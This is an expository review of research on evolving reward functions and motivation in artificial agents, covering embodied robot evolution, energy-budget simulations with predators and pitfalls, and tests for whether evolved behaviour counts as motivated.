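Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution can produce both extrinsic and intrinsic motivation by the same process, which favours whatever rewards make agents fitter. In their view, the rewards that people call extrinsic, such as the reward for sex, have a fairly direct link to reproductive success, while those called intrinsic, such as the reward for childhood play, have a more distant one. There is no sharp boundary between the two. Even sex only makes descendants more likely, so strictly speaking every primary reward is some distance from fitness itself.

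Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology does separate intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, according to whether the reward depends on what the agent's signals mean. The bird's reward for neglected actions is intrinsic by this test, because the formula would be the same in any world. The reward for half-open boxes in the first experiment would be extrinsic, because it works only if a particular signal means that a box is half-open, yet Singh and colleagues present it as an example of intrinsic motivation. Baldassarre's distinction by function fits their view better, because playing with the boxes gives the agent a skill that becomes useful later.

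The typology and the continuum can both be right, because Oudeyer and Kaplan classify the formula of a reward, while Singh and colleagues classify its relation to fitness in a particular world. That relation can change while the reward stays the same. In the constant condition, a meal can come one step after the agent opens a box, so the reward for opening boxes is almost as directly related to fitness as the reward for eating. During the foodless half of the step condition, the benefit of opening a box may be thousands of steps away.

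This makes the continuum hard to use for classifying artificial agents. Inspecting a robot's reward function is enough to tell whether it rewards surprise, but judging how directly surprise serves fitness also requires knowing the robot's world and what counts as fitness there. The continuum is more useful for explaining why animals have both kinds of motivation. Natural selection can produce curiosity without a separate mechanism, provided that curious animals leave more offspring.

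### Later searches for reward functions

Selection among Ackley and Littman's agents came only from births and deaths. Batali and Grundy, however, wrote a fitness function by hand, as did Singh and colleagues and the other researchers who searched for reward functions in this period. In 2008, for example, Stefan Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find temporary hints and learning settings that improved a learner's performance. In the same year, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya evolved intrinsic rewards for agents that had to satisfy extrinsic rewards as constraints.

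Testing each candidate for a whole lifetime is slow. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, avoided this by adjusting the intrinsic reward while the agent was learning. Their method estimates how a small change in the intrinsic reward would alter the agent's policy and how the new policy would affect the task reward, then changes the intrinsic reward in the direction that should increase the task reward. Alet and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning Curiosity Algorithms*, searched for complete curiosity rules written as short programs and ranked them by the performance of the agents that used them.

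A search from 2026 lets the reward change as the agent develops. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added three signals to the reward for completing a task:

- Agency gives 1 whenever the agent's position, direction or load changes.
- Novelty gives $1/\sqrt{N}$, where *N* is the number of visits to the current state.
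- Reactivity increases as the agent gets closer to the goal.

The three signals are meant to imitate stages of human development. Newborns discover that they can cause things, older infants seek novelty, and adolescents respond strongly to reward. Fifteen numbers describe how the weights of the signals rise and fall during training. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best numbers and trained an agent from scratch to test each candidate. Fitness was the agent's average score on the task alone.

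In the first task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a square. All four evolved schedules did better than the task reward alone, scoring from 0.672 to 0.744 compared with 0.668. In the second task, which involved two doors and a ball, only one schedule did better, at 0.902 compared with 0.871. Two of the others averaged 0.266 because seven of their ten agents failed completely.

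The improvements are small compared with the differences between individual agents, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports no significance tests. On the second task, the search never improved on its first batch of random candidates. Each search also used a single random seed, so a schedule could succeed by suiting one particular agent. This may explain the complete failures.

The most consistent result is that every evolved schedule began with novelty as the strongest signal, whereas the human sequence begins with agency. Agents given a hand-designed version of the human sequence scored zero on both tasks. This is weak evidence about human development, because the fitness function counted only success at one small task. Agency could raise fitness only by helping an agent reach a square or pick up a ball within a few hundred thousand to two million steps of training, while an infant's early discoveries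 can help with almost anything it does later.

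## Rewards evolved by birth and death alone, 2011 to 2025

In 1991 Ackley and Littman let reward functions evolve through births and deaths alone. Most later researchers went back to hand-written fitness functions, but work in robotics eventually revived Ackley and Littman's approach.

### Robots that select one another

In embodied evolution, robots share a space and pass genes directly to one another, so no central program has to compare them and pick the parents. Watson, Ficici and Pollack introduced the method in 2002, according to Elfwing's *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007). Their eight small robots evolved controllers for driving towards a light. Every robot broadcast its genes to its neighbours, and the more successful ones broadcast more often and accepted fewer genes. Selection was local, but the researchers still chose the task. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*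 (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) lists similar experiments with tasks such as avoiding obstacles, foraging and self-assembly.

Stefan Elfwing worked on the Cyber Rodent project, which built robots that have to keep themselves alive and reproduce, to study where animals' rewards and emotions come from. A Cyber Rodent is a rat-like robot on wheels, with a camera, a magnetic jaw for picking up battery packs and an infrared port for exchanging genes. The project had only four robots, so each one ran a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it.

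In an early version of the system, agents exchanged estimates of their fitness when they mated. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, removed these estimates. (A journal published the paper in 2011.) Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, describe a later experiment with the same method, which they ran in simulation:

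1. Each of four robots hosts 20 virtual agents. An agent has control for up to 1,200 time steps, or just under five minutes, and dies early if its energy runs out.
2. The agent learns from scratch to capture batteries and to mate. Each success earns a reward of 1.
3. Two robots that face each other within range can mate by exchanging genes. The higher an agent's energy, the more likely it is to produce offspring.
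4. When all 20 agents in a robot have lived out their time or died, the next 20 come from a random draw among their offspring.

An agent with more offspring has a greater chance of its genes being drawn, so genes that help agents survive and mate spread without a computed score. In the 2007 experiments, the method did about as well as standard centralised selection, and better in the early generations. Elfwing and colleagues also transferred the best solutions to two real robots. Doya and Taniguchi (2019) report in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* that 40 generations in simulation produced distinct reward functions for seeing a battery and seeing another robot.

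These evolved rewards, however, were only temporary hints, which leave the best policy unchanged. An agent might, for example, gain a little reward for approaching a battery and lose it again for moving away. The designers had fixed the main rewards for batteries and mating, so no agent could have evolved to be indifferent to batteries. In the 2014 version, 42 of an agent's 51 genes set the hints. Good hints mattered because agents that needed one time step less per mating had about one more offspring on average. In the 2007 experiments, the setting for random exploration fell quickly to zero. Elfwing links this to the hints, which reduce the need to explore.

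Another five genes controlled when an agent looked for batteries and when it looked for a mate. Elfwing and Doya found that two strategies evolved over 1,000 generations. Foragers went for any battery they could see and mated only if another agent was facing them. Trackers with enough energy followed a potential mate and waited for it to turn round. Of 70 populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and 9 were mixed.

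The researchers tested whether a mixture could last by setting up groups with fixed proportions of foragers and trackers and counting each type's offspring. Foragers did better the rarer they were, because they relied on trackers to do the waiting. The two types did equally well when about a quarter of the group were foragers. Selection by birth and death can therefore maintain two types in one population, because each type's success depends on how many of the other there are.

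### An energy budget in place of a score

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let the main rewards evolve too. Their agents are circles in a walled, two-dimensional world. They sense food, walls and other agents in front of them, move by applying a force to each side of the body, and eat by touching food with their front.

At each step, an agent's energy *e* changes as follows:

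$$e \leftarrow e + n - 0.00002\,|a| - 0.001$$

Here *n* is the number of food items it has just eaten and |*a*| is the strength of its motor output. One item is enough for 1,000 steps at rest or about 300 at full force.

The agent's energy and its age *t* determine its probability of dying at each step, called the hazard:

$$h(t,e) = \frac{\kappa_h}{1+\alpha_e \exp(\beta_e e)} + \alpha_t \exp(\beta_t t)$$

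The first term is the risk from hunger, which falls as energy rises. The second is the risk from ageing, which grows exponentially. With the experiment's settings, this second risk is about 55 times as high at a million steps as at birth. Even an agent that never went hungry would have a 7% chance of living that long.

The probability of having a child at each step rises with energy:

$$b(e) = \frac{\kappa_b}{1+\exp(-\beta_b e)}$$

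(The equation in the preprint lacks the minus sign, but without it births would fall as energy rises, contrary to the description.) Reproduction needs only one parent, which gives 40% of its energy to the child. The child appears nearby if there is room, so crowding also limits births.

Each agent inherits two numbers, a weight for food and a weight for movement, which set its reward for life:

$$r = w_{\text{food}}\, n + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a|$$

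The founders' weights are close to zero and can have either sign. A child's weights differ from its parent's by random amounts. Half of all mutations change a weight by less than 0.02, but about one in 80 changes it by more than 1. All weights stay between −10 and 10.

A child inherits nothing that its parent learned. It starts with a random neural network as its policy and updates it every 1,024 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A child born to a parent with 20 units of energy starts with 8, enough for about 2,500 steps at full force, which leaves time for two policy updates. A newborn therefore has to find food before it has learned much about how to look for it.

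### Rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, each time starting with 50 agents and continuing for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. They examined the last 5,000 agents of each run. The food weight was positive in nearly all of these agents, and usually above 4. The movement weight became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in the other three.

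Large weights alone are poor evidence of selection, because mutations of this kind produce them by chance. After 350 generations without selection, about half the lineages would have a weight above 7 or below −7 if there were no limit at 10. Kanagawa and Doya checked for this effect by simulating up to 1,000 successive random mutations, which scattered the weights in all directions.

The consistent sign of the food weight is better evidence. Agents in the same run may share a recent ancestor, so it is safest to count each run as one observation. The food weight would then be positive in all five runs by chance about 3% of the time. It was also positive when the researchers enlarged the world or moved the food around, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

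The movement weights are harder to interpret, since chance alone would typically produce a split like this one, with positive weights in two runs and negative weights in three. Their sizes suggest some selection, however. The negative weights stayed small, probably because an agent with a heavy penalty for moving would learn to sit still and starve.

The positive weights surprised Kanagawa and Doya, because moving uses energy. They guess that a reward for moving acts as a drive to explore. A newborn that has never eaten has received no food reward to learn from, but a reward for moving still makes it move. The same reward could interfere with foraging once the agent has learned how to forage, so they suggest that rewards may need to change between childhood and adulthood.

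The guess is plausible because the learning algorithm had no built-in bonus for trying varied actions, and a reward for moving may have filled that gap. The movement reward can also be large. With a movement weight of 1, an agent at full force receives more reward in four steps than it would from a meal with a food weight of 4. But it receives the same movement reward whichever direction it goes, so the food reward can still determine its direction.

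Another of their experiments fits the guess less well. They put the food in a cluster that jumped to a new corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items. The agents had to find the food again after each jump, so a drive to explore should have been more valuable than before. Yet the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya argue that learning matters more when food is concentrated in one place, and that this favours rewards that save energy. A direct test of the exploration idea would compare how soon newborns with and without the movement reward find their first meal.

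They also varied the size of the world and the position of the food:

| World | Items eaten per 1,000 steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | Positive, usually above 4 | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
| A third larger | 0.8 | Positive | Similar, but somewhat lower |
| A quarter smaller | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
| Food clustered in the centre | 3.9 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
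| Food moving between corners | 0.96 | Positive | Mostly negative |

Where food was easy to get, reward functions barely evolved. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, since agents in such a world can survive with almost any reward function. But weak selection should have let the weights drift, and in the smaller world they hardly moved. Agents there lived much longer, so ten million steps probably covered fewer generations, leaving less time for selection or drift.

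Two further experiments added a second kind of food that agents could tell apart from the first. When this food had a fifth of the normal energy, its weight ranged from clearly negative to positive. A negative weight may help by making agents concentrate on better food. When the second food was poisonous and reduced the agent's energy, its weight was still positive in most runs.

A taste for poison could persist because agents could survive it. The world held up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, and a poisonous item took away roughly half as much energy as a normal one provided, so an agent that ate both kinds in those proportions would still gain energy. The weight for normal food was reliably positive in both experiments. Selection kept the most important reward stable but let the less important ones drift, even when they did some harm.

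### Predators, prey and pitfalls

In 2025 the same two researchers added a second species that hunts the first. Both species learn during their lives and inherit their reward weights. Leaving out fixed scaling factors, the reward has this form:

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\, n + w_{\text{act}}\, |a| + w_{\text{prey}}\, v_{\text{prey}} + w_{\text{pred}}\, v_{\text{pred}}$$

The two new inputs, $v_{\text{prey}}$ and $v_{\text{pred}}$, represent the sight of prey and of predators. In a prey agent, a negative weight for predators works like fear, because the agent loses reward whenever it sees a predator. It can therefore learn to avoid predators without being caught first. A positive weight for prey makes it seek out other prey.

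The main experiment used five random seeds and lasted about 480 generations of prey. Fear-like weights came to dominate in most runs, but attraction to predators was more common in two. This attraction could evolve when prey also had a positive weight for one another and when predators had only a weak reward for seeing prey. Such predators hardly pursue prey, so they are presumably less dangerous to approach.

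In one run, a sociable lineage with little fear lived alongside a more fearful one, which eventually replaced it. Coexistence alone is therefore weak evidence that two motivations are in balance. Elfwing and Doya had stronger evidence that their foragers and trackers were in balance because they tested fixed mixtures of the two.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why rewards may never settle in such a world. It defines a reward function as aligned with evolution if an agent that maximises the reward also maximises its fitness. When other agents are learning too, their behaviour changes what makes an agent fit, and so changes the best-aligned reward. For example, how much fear helps prey depends on how keenly the predators hunt, which depends on the predators' own weights.

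Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had larger mouths, which made prey easier to catch. When the prey had more food, the number of predators rose and the number of prey fell, yet a smaller share of the prey showed fear. With less food, more of the prey avoided one another, apparently because foraging alone was easier.

Some predators with large mouths evolved a negative weight for eating. The researchers suggest that this restraint keeps predators from wiping out their food supply. In one run with large mouths, the predators had high weights for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population crashed, and the predators died out after two million steps. During the crash, the prey's average weight for predators dropped suddenly, which suggests that prey attracted to predators were eaten first.

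Restraint is hard to explain by its benefit to the population, because a greedy predator can have more offspring than its restrained neighbours until the prey run out. The results may also overstate how often restraint evolves, because the researchers mostly report runs in which both species survived, and greedy predators are more likely to be in the runs that ended in extinction.

Finally, they replaced the predators with pitfalls, fixed places where an agent lost 10 units of energy. The weight for seeing a pitfall was positive in all five reported runs, so the agents had evolved an attraction to pitfalls rather than a fear of them. Food tended to collect around the pitfalls, so agents that approached them could eat more. Many died there, but a well-fed agent could survive three or four falls. The reward function had a weight for eating food but none for seeing it, so the sight of a pitfall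 may have served as a substitute for the sight of food.

### What the designers still chose

In these simulations nobody ranked the agents, but the researchers made many choices that affected which motivations could evolve:

- They chose the inputs to the reward function. An agent in the 2024 study could evolve a liking for movement because movement was one of its two inputs. It could not evolve a liking for company.
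- They made the reward a weighted sum. An agent could not inherit a reward for moving only when hungry, for example.
- They designed the metabolism, including what each food provides and what each movement costs, and the curves that link energy and age to birth and death.
- They supplied the learning algorithm and its settings, and the rule that each newborn starts from a random policy.
- They set the size of mutations and the limits on the weights.

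They also tuned the settings so that populations would survive. For the 2024 study, Kanagawa and Doya tried five metabolisms with ten runs each, lasting up to about a million steps:

| Energy used per step at rest | Extra energy per unit of motor output | Runs ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.00003 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.00004 | 100% |
| 0.0015 | 0.00002 | 30% |
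| 0.002 | 0.00002 | 90% |

They chose the only metabolism under which no population died out. When movement used twice as much energy, all ten populations died out. The results therefore come from a narrow range of conditions, mild enough for agents with nearly random rewards to survive at first but hard enough for better rewards to make a difference.

The predator study also left out runs. It used five of six runs with scarce food and five of thirteen with plentiful food. In the pitfall experiment, two of the seven populations died out. Leaving out these runs is reasonable if the question is which rewards evolve in populations that last, but the reported results can't show how often evolution produces rewards that destroy a population.

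### A preference without a designer's sign

The founders in the 2024 study had no consistent liking for food, and nobody programmed food to be rewarding. Their descendants valued it because agents that did so had more offspring. In this sense, a motivation emerged from births and deaths. Selection set the direction and strength of the agents' rewards, but only for the things the designers had made it possible to reward.

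Energy is partly an implicit score, since agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Anyone who writes such rules can guess that a liking for food will evolve. But the outcome also depends on which other agents are alive, because agents compete for food and space and, in the later study, eat one another. Few people would have predicted an attraction to poison, predators or pitfalls from the rules alone.

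None of these rewards is curiosity in the formal sense. By Oudeyer and Kaplan's test, rewards for food and for the sight of predators are extrinsic because they depend on what particular signals mean. The reward for moving comes closest, but it doesn't depend on what the agent expects, knows or can do. An agent gets the same reward for circling a familiar corner as for crossing unknown ground, and the reward doesn't fade as the agent learns. It is more like the activity drive that psychologists added to Hull's theory than Berlyne's curiosity.

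Some of the robot research uses "intrinsic" more loosely. *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (2008) applies the term to rewards for intermediate states, which help an agent explore on the way to its goals. Doya and Taniguchi see a role for intrinsic rewards in guiding exploration once agents can survive and reproduce, but the experiments so far have evolved only the rewards for survival and reproduction.

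Curiosity could not evolve here because, as in Ackley and Littman's world, the reward function had no access to the agent's own learning. *Habitats* (2026) uses more flexible reward functions. Each is a Python program that receives the agent's action, the states before and after it, and some information about the environment. The program can also keep a memory until the end of an episode, so it could in principle count visits to each state and reward novelty. But it does not receive the agent's predictions, so it would have to build and train its own predictor to reward surprise or learning progress.

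## Evolved behaviour that looks motivated but has no reward signal

Kanagawa and Doya's agents inherited reward weights and learned from the resulting rewards. In other simulations, the agents compute no reward. Each agent inherits the network that chooses its actions, and networks that keep their agents alive are copied more often. The descendants search for food, dodge enemies and make long trips for supplies. It isn't obvious that an agent with no reward function can be hungry or cautious, though it is natural to describe these agents that way.

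### Tests for motivation

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. Burton and Balleine (2022) point out in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that an animal's approach to food can look almost the same whether it is an innate response, a learned response to a signal, a habit or an action chosen for its result, even though a different process controls each. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes too.

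The table lists four such tests and whether a fixed reflex could pass each one. A fixed reflex here means a rule that maps the agent's current inputs to an action and never changes with experience.

| Test | Example | Can a fixed reflex pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on internal state | A rat seeks food when hungry and ignores it when full | Yes, if the body's energy level is one of the inputs |
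| It persists past obstacles | The rat keeps trying after someone blocks its path | Only while the stimulus that triggers the reflex is present |
| It uses varied means | The rat climbs, digs or swims to the same food | Partly. "Step towards the smell" works from any starting point, but not if the rat must first move away from the food to get round a wall |
| It changes when the outcome loses its value | The rat stops working for a food it has just had enough of | Not if the rat had to learn which action brings which food |

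Psychologists call the last of these devaluation. *The drive to strive* describes a version in which the experimenter lets an animal eat one of two foods until it wants no more. Suppose a rat has learned that the left lever gives pellets and the right lever gives sugar water. It fills up on pellets and then chooses between the levers. Neither lever delivers anything during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new. If it prefers the right lever, it must be using what it knows about each lever's result. A rat that presses out of habit would press both as before. A reflex could pass the test only if it already linked being full of pellets to avoiding the left lever, and it would fail once the experimenter swapped what the levers deliver and retrained the animal.

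The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines motivation strictly, as a state directed at a goal that an animal can learn to act for. He excludes approach responses and taxes, which are built-in movements towards or away from a stimulus, even when they depend on the animal's internal state.

Burton and Balleine cite experiments in which food-deprived rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten while hungry. An animal can therefore have a need without yet being motivated to meet it. Likewise, labelling one of a network's inputs "hunger" does not by itself show that the agent is motivated to eat.

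### Agents that sense their own energy

Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev (2001), in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, gave their agents two such inputs. The agents lived in a row of 900 cells where patches of grass appeared at random. Each agent saw only its own cell and the two beside it. It could rest, move, jump, eat or mate, and it died when its energy *R* ran out. The inputs were a motivation to find food, $M_E$, and a motivation to mate, $M_R$:

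$$M_E = \max\left\{\frac{R_0 - R}{R_0},\, 0\right\} \qquad M_R = \min\left\{\frac{R}{R_1},\, 1\right\}$$

$R_0$ is an ideal energy level, and $R_1$, the level suited to reproduction, is half of $R_0$. An agent at a tenth of the ideal level has a food motivation of 0.9 and a mating motivation of 0.2. At the ideal level, its food motivation is 0 and its mating motivation is 1.

The researchers wrote these formulas and gave the founders simple instincts to eat grass, mate with neighbours and jump away from crowds. But the connections from the two motivations to the actions started at zero, so evolution determined what effect, if any, the motivations had. In a second series of runs, the researchers suppressed the motivation inputs.

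| Chance of new grass per cell and step | With motivations | Without motivations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Survived | Died out |
| 1 in 20 | Survived, with a larger final population | Survived |

Agents without the inputs followed three rules: go to visible grass and eat it, try to mate with any visible neighbour, and otherwise rest. Agents with the inputs evolved a second level of control over these rules, in which low energy suppressed mating and high energy made it the main activity. This probably helped them survive at the middle food level, because even a failed attempt to mate used 20 times as much energy as a step of rest.

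Burtsev and colleagues call this the emergence of purposeful behaviour. It passes the internal-state test, but so would any reflex that depends on energy level. A hungry agent that saw no grass mostly rested instead of searching. This was a workable policy because, at the middle food level, a new patch appeared in an agent's view about every 67 steps and supplied enough energy for 200 steps of rest. The comparison therefore shows that sensing its own energy level helps an agent. The comparison may also have removed information about how ready neighbours were to mate, which agents could normally see.

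### Staying alive in Pong

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the reward in standard Atari games and robot tasks with conditions under which an agent died. Each agent was a small network in one cell of a row. At every step, the agent had some chance of putting a mutated copy of itself into a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. Agents that lived longer left more copies.

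In the simplest task, an agent died when it let a pole fall off a cart. The first 200 agents lived for about 100 steps on average. Soon after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the row.

In Pong, an agent died when its opponent scored. The population evolved to hold the paddle in one spot, where the predictable opponent always returned the ball, so the game never ended. In Space Invaders, agents shot every alien but one and then dodged its fire, because clearing the screen would have ended the game and killed them.

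The Pong agent prolongs the game by keeping still, and nothing suggests it would try something else if the opponent changed. This is a reason to doubt that these agents wanted to prolong the game.

Some agents also needed energy, which they got by doing a task. A robot arm that had to touch targets evolved to spin rapidly and sweep through every possible target position. When Schmidgall and Hays made movement use energy, slow and precise reaching evolved instead. One would expect a motivated agent to change its behaviour in this way, but here the change happened over generations, without any individual arm having to detect that spinning now used energy.

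The researchers' choice of what kills an agent also shapes behaviour, much as a reward would. In the tank game BattleZone, agents that had to destroy tanks for energy destroyed a median of 102 before losing their five lives. Without that requirement, agents avoided tanks.

### Populations that change their own world

In Schmidgall and Hays's experiments, agents mainly competed for cells. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes simulations in which thousands of agents shared one world for a million steps without a reset. Food spread faster where there was already more of it, so agents that ate everything nearby destroyed their own supply. An agent reproduced if it kept its energy above a threshold for long enough. Three of the five populations collapsed, and most of the published analysis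 concerns one of the survivors.

Some agents there travelled in nearly straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread. To find out what controlled this restraint, Hamon and colleagues moved 50 evolved agents, one at a time, into small test worlds with different amounts of food. Nine of them ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. Their networks' weights did not change during the tests, but each network had a memory that could carry information from one step to the next.

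The researchers had switched off regrowth in these test worlds, so agents gained nothing by leaving food uneaten, but the nine still held back. This resembles a devaluation test, which the agents failed, although they may not have had time to discover that the food no longer grew back. Their restraint seems to depend on how much food they see, not on whether leaving some uneaten benefits them.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents that had no memory. The agents needed water, energy and biomass, and sensed how much of each they carried. On a map with a beach, agents that wandered ashore usually couldn't find their way back. They died there, which moved the biomass from the sea to the land, and in one run the whole population starved. Agents with a compass evolved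 to make regular trips inland for biomass and back to the water.

The agents making these trips have no memory, so they can respond only to what they sense at that moment, even though the trips look planned. A rule such as "walk inland when full of water and towards the sea when low" would be enough to produce them. The results on other maps fit this reading. All four populations with compasses evolved the trips on an island, and so did all four on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. Around a lake, where no single direction works, two of the four populations died out. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this happened because there was no simple rule to follow.

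### From learning by reward to learning without it

None of these networks changed its weights during an agent's life. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) evolved agents that did learn, but stopped needing a reward to learn from.

In each attempt, an agent had ten steps to get as close as possible to a target. It saw the target's position relative to itself, but in a view rotated by an unknown angle, which stayed the same for 50 attempts. It received a reward at the end of each attempt, which was larger the closer it got. An agent can also work out the angle without the reward. If it steps east, the target should appear to shift west in an unrotated view. If the target appears to shift south instead, the view is rotated by a quarter turn.

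Each agent had two ways to learn. One was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other was neuromodulation, in which some parts of a network change the connections in other parts. The neuromodulation had access to the agent's observations and actions but not to the reward. In the run that Arnold and colleagues analysed most closely, evolution went through four phases:

1. By generation 3, agents learned from reward.
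2. From generation 5, neuromodulation helped, but couldn't produce useful learning by itself.
3. From about generation 10, agents could learn by neuromodulation alone, and learning from reward contributed less and less.
4. After about generation 100, learning from reward contributed almost nothing. By the end, its learning rate was zero.

The final agent performed well within 10 attempts, while the standard algorithm starting from scratch needed more than 3,000, but the evolutionary run that produced the agent used about 480 million attempts. Agents from early in the run set off in random directions and learned by trial and error. Those from late in the run all began their first attempt by moving in roughly the same direction, as if running a small experiment, and then curved towards the target.

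Populations that started with neuromodulation alone made no progress in 1,500 generations. Arnold and colleagues conclude that evolution first used reward to identify which behaviour was worth learning, and that mutations then produced a faster way to learn it. They call this a variant of the Baldwin effect in which the inherited trait is a way of learning rather than a finished behaviour. The transition was easier in their model than it would be in nature, because many mutations copied the results of the parent's learning. Reproduction also still depended on a designer's score, the average reward over an agent's lifetime.

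The final agent adapts how it approaches the target with each new rotation, which a fixed reflex can't do, but its goal is fixed. If someone reversed the reward to penalise approaching the target, an early agent could learn to stay away. The final agent would keep approaching, because the reversal wouldn't change anything it learns from.

### A hunger drive that evolution turned down

Designers often build in a drive because it seems obviously useful. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, October 2026) tests that assumption with two simulated robots that had to find a patch of food they could detect only by driving over it. In some versions, an evolved network competed for control with two innate behaviours, exploring at random and avoiding obstacles. Hunger, fear, nearby obstacles and the network's bid determined which behaviour took over.

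The designer had made hunger promote exploration. In three runs, he let these influences evolve along with the network:

| Influence | Set by hand | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger on exploring | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| Obstacles on avoiding | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Obstacles on the network | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

The influence of hunger on exploring fell in all three runs, and in one it reversed. This is weak evidence by itself, because seventeen such settings could evolve, and chance alone would move about four of them in the same direction in every run. The robots' performance is more convincing. Robots with hand-set priorities spent 26% of their time on the food, those with evolved priorities 36%, and those with only the network 59%. Montes-Gonzalez found that the innate behaviours kept interrupting the network's search, and that the avoidance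 reflex treated the other robot as an obstacle.

Hunger may still have affected the evolved robots, because it was also an input to the network, but its link to one behaviour had changed. Anyone who inferred the robots' motivation from the label "hunger drive" would have misjudged how they searched.

### Exploration without a bonus

In single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, which involves no evolution, researchers show an agent one state to reach and give it no reward and no bonus for exploring. The agent still explores effectively, and Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. In earlier work, an agent trained this way learned to handle objects before it had ever reached its goal.

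The agent learns a list of numbers ψ(*s*) for each state, and another, φ(*s*, *a*), for each action in each state. Training makes φ(*s*, *a*) resemble the lists of states that tend to follow that action, and differ from those of other states. The agent then prefers actions whose list resembles that of the goal *g*. If training works as intended, φ(*s*, *a*) is the average of ψ over future states, with later ones counting for less. Multiplying both sides by ψ(*g*) gives

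$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\right]$$

The right-hand side is a return, apart from the constant 1 − γ. The agent therefore behaves as if it received a reward in each state equal to that state's similarity to the goal, although nobody specified such a reward.

At first all the lists are nearly the same, so every state looks like the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, it is trained to tell those states apart. The part their lists share doesn't help with this, so it shrinks, and the visited states look less like the goal. Unvisited states still look like the goal, so the agent goes towards them. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent keeps using that path.

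Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by changing the lists directly. When they gave a patch of one room the same list as the goal, the agent often detoured through the patch, even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite list, the agent avoided the room and took other routes. Both results show that the similarity controls where the agent goes.

### When "motivation" explains behaviour

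An agent can be motivated without a reward signal if something inside it directs its behaviour towards an outcome. If the behaviour is the only evidence of such a mechanism, calling the agent motivated just describes that behaviour in other words. For example, saying that the Pong agent wants a long game only summarises which of its ancestors survived.

The word explains something when it refers to a quantity that researchers can change independently and that predicts behaviour they haven't yet seen. Similarity to the goal does this well, because it predicts detours that someone who knew only that the agent "wants to reach the goal" would not have predicted. The energy inputs in Burtsev and colleagues' model do this to a lesser extent, since one change in energy shifts both eating and mating. That is enough for a simple drive, but not for a goal in Rolls's sense.

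For most of the evolved agents, nobody has done the experiment that would show whether their behaviour is motivated. It would be easy to do with Bejjani and colleagues' agents. A researcher could give a false low-water reading to an agent that has plenty of water and see whether it turns back to the sea. If it did, thirst would be a reasonable name for the state that the reading produces. The researcher could then block the agent's usual route with a wall to see whether it can look for water or can only walk in the direction that led its ancestors there.

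## Whether evolved motivations last when the world changes

Selection tunes a reward function to the conditions in which an agent's ancestors lived. Those conditions change, often because the agents themselves eat the food, crowd the space and alter one another's behaviour. An inherited reward function usually changes only over generations, and in the meantime each new agent still learns to maximise the old reward. The gap between reward and fitness can grow until agents are rewarded for behaviour that kills them.

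### How the gap opens

Suppose that each agent in a population gathers ten items of food a day. A berry contains 3 units of energy and takes 1 unit to fetch, for a net gain of 2. A leaf contains 1 unit and takes no energy to fetch. Selection has produced a reward of 2 for a berry and 1 for a leaf, which matches the net energy gain from each. The agents then multiply and strip the nearby bushes, until fetching a berry takes 4 units.

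| Ten items a day | Reward | Energy gained at first | Energy gained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berries | 20 | +20 | −10 |
| Leaves | 10 | +10 | +10 |

After the change, the agents that are best at earning reward starve first. Trying the leaves doesn't help them, because a day of eating berries gives more reward than a day of eating leaves.

An agent that planned far ahead and discounted later rewards only slightly could do better. With 50 units of energy stored, it can live on berries for five days and earn a reward of 100, while eating leaves would earn it more than 100 in total by the eleventh day. But it would have to foresee its own starvation, because it would die before it could learn from the experience.

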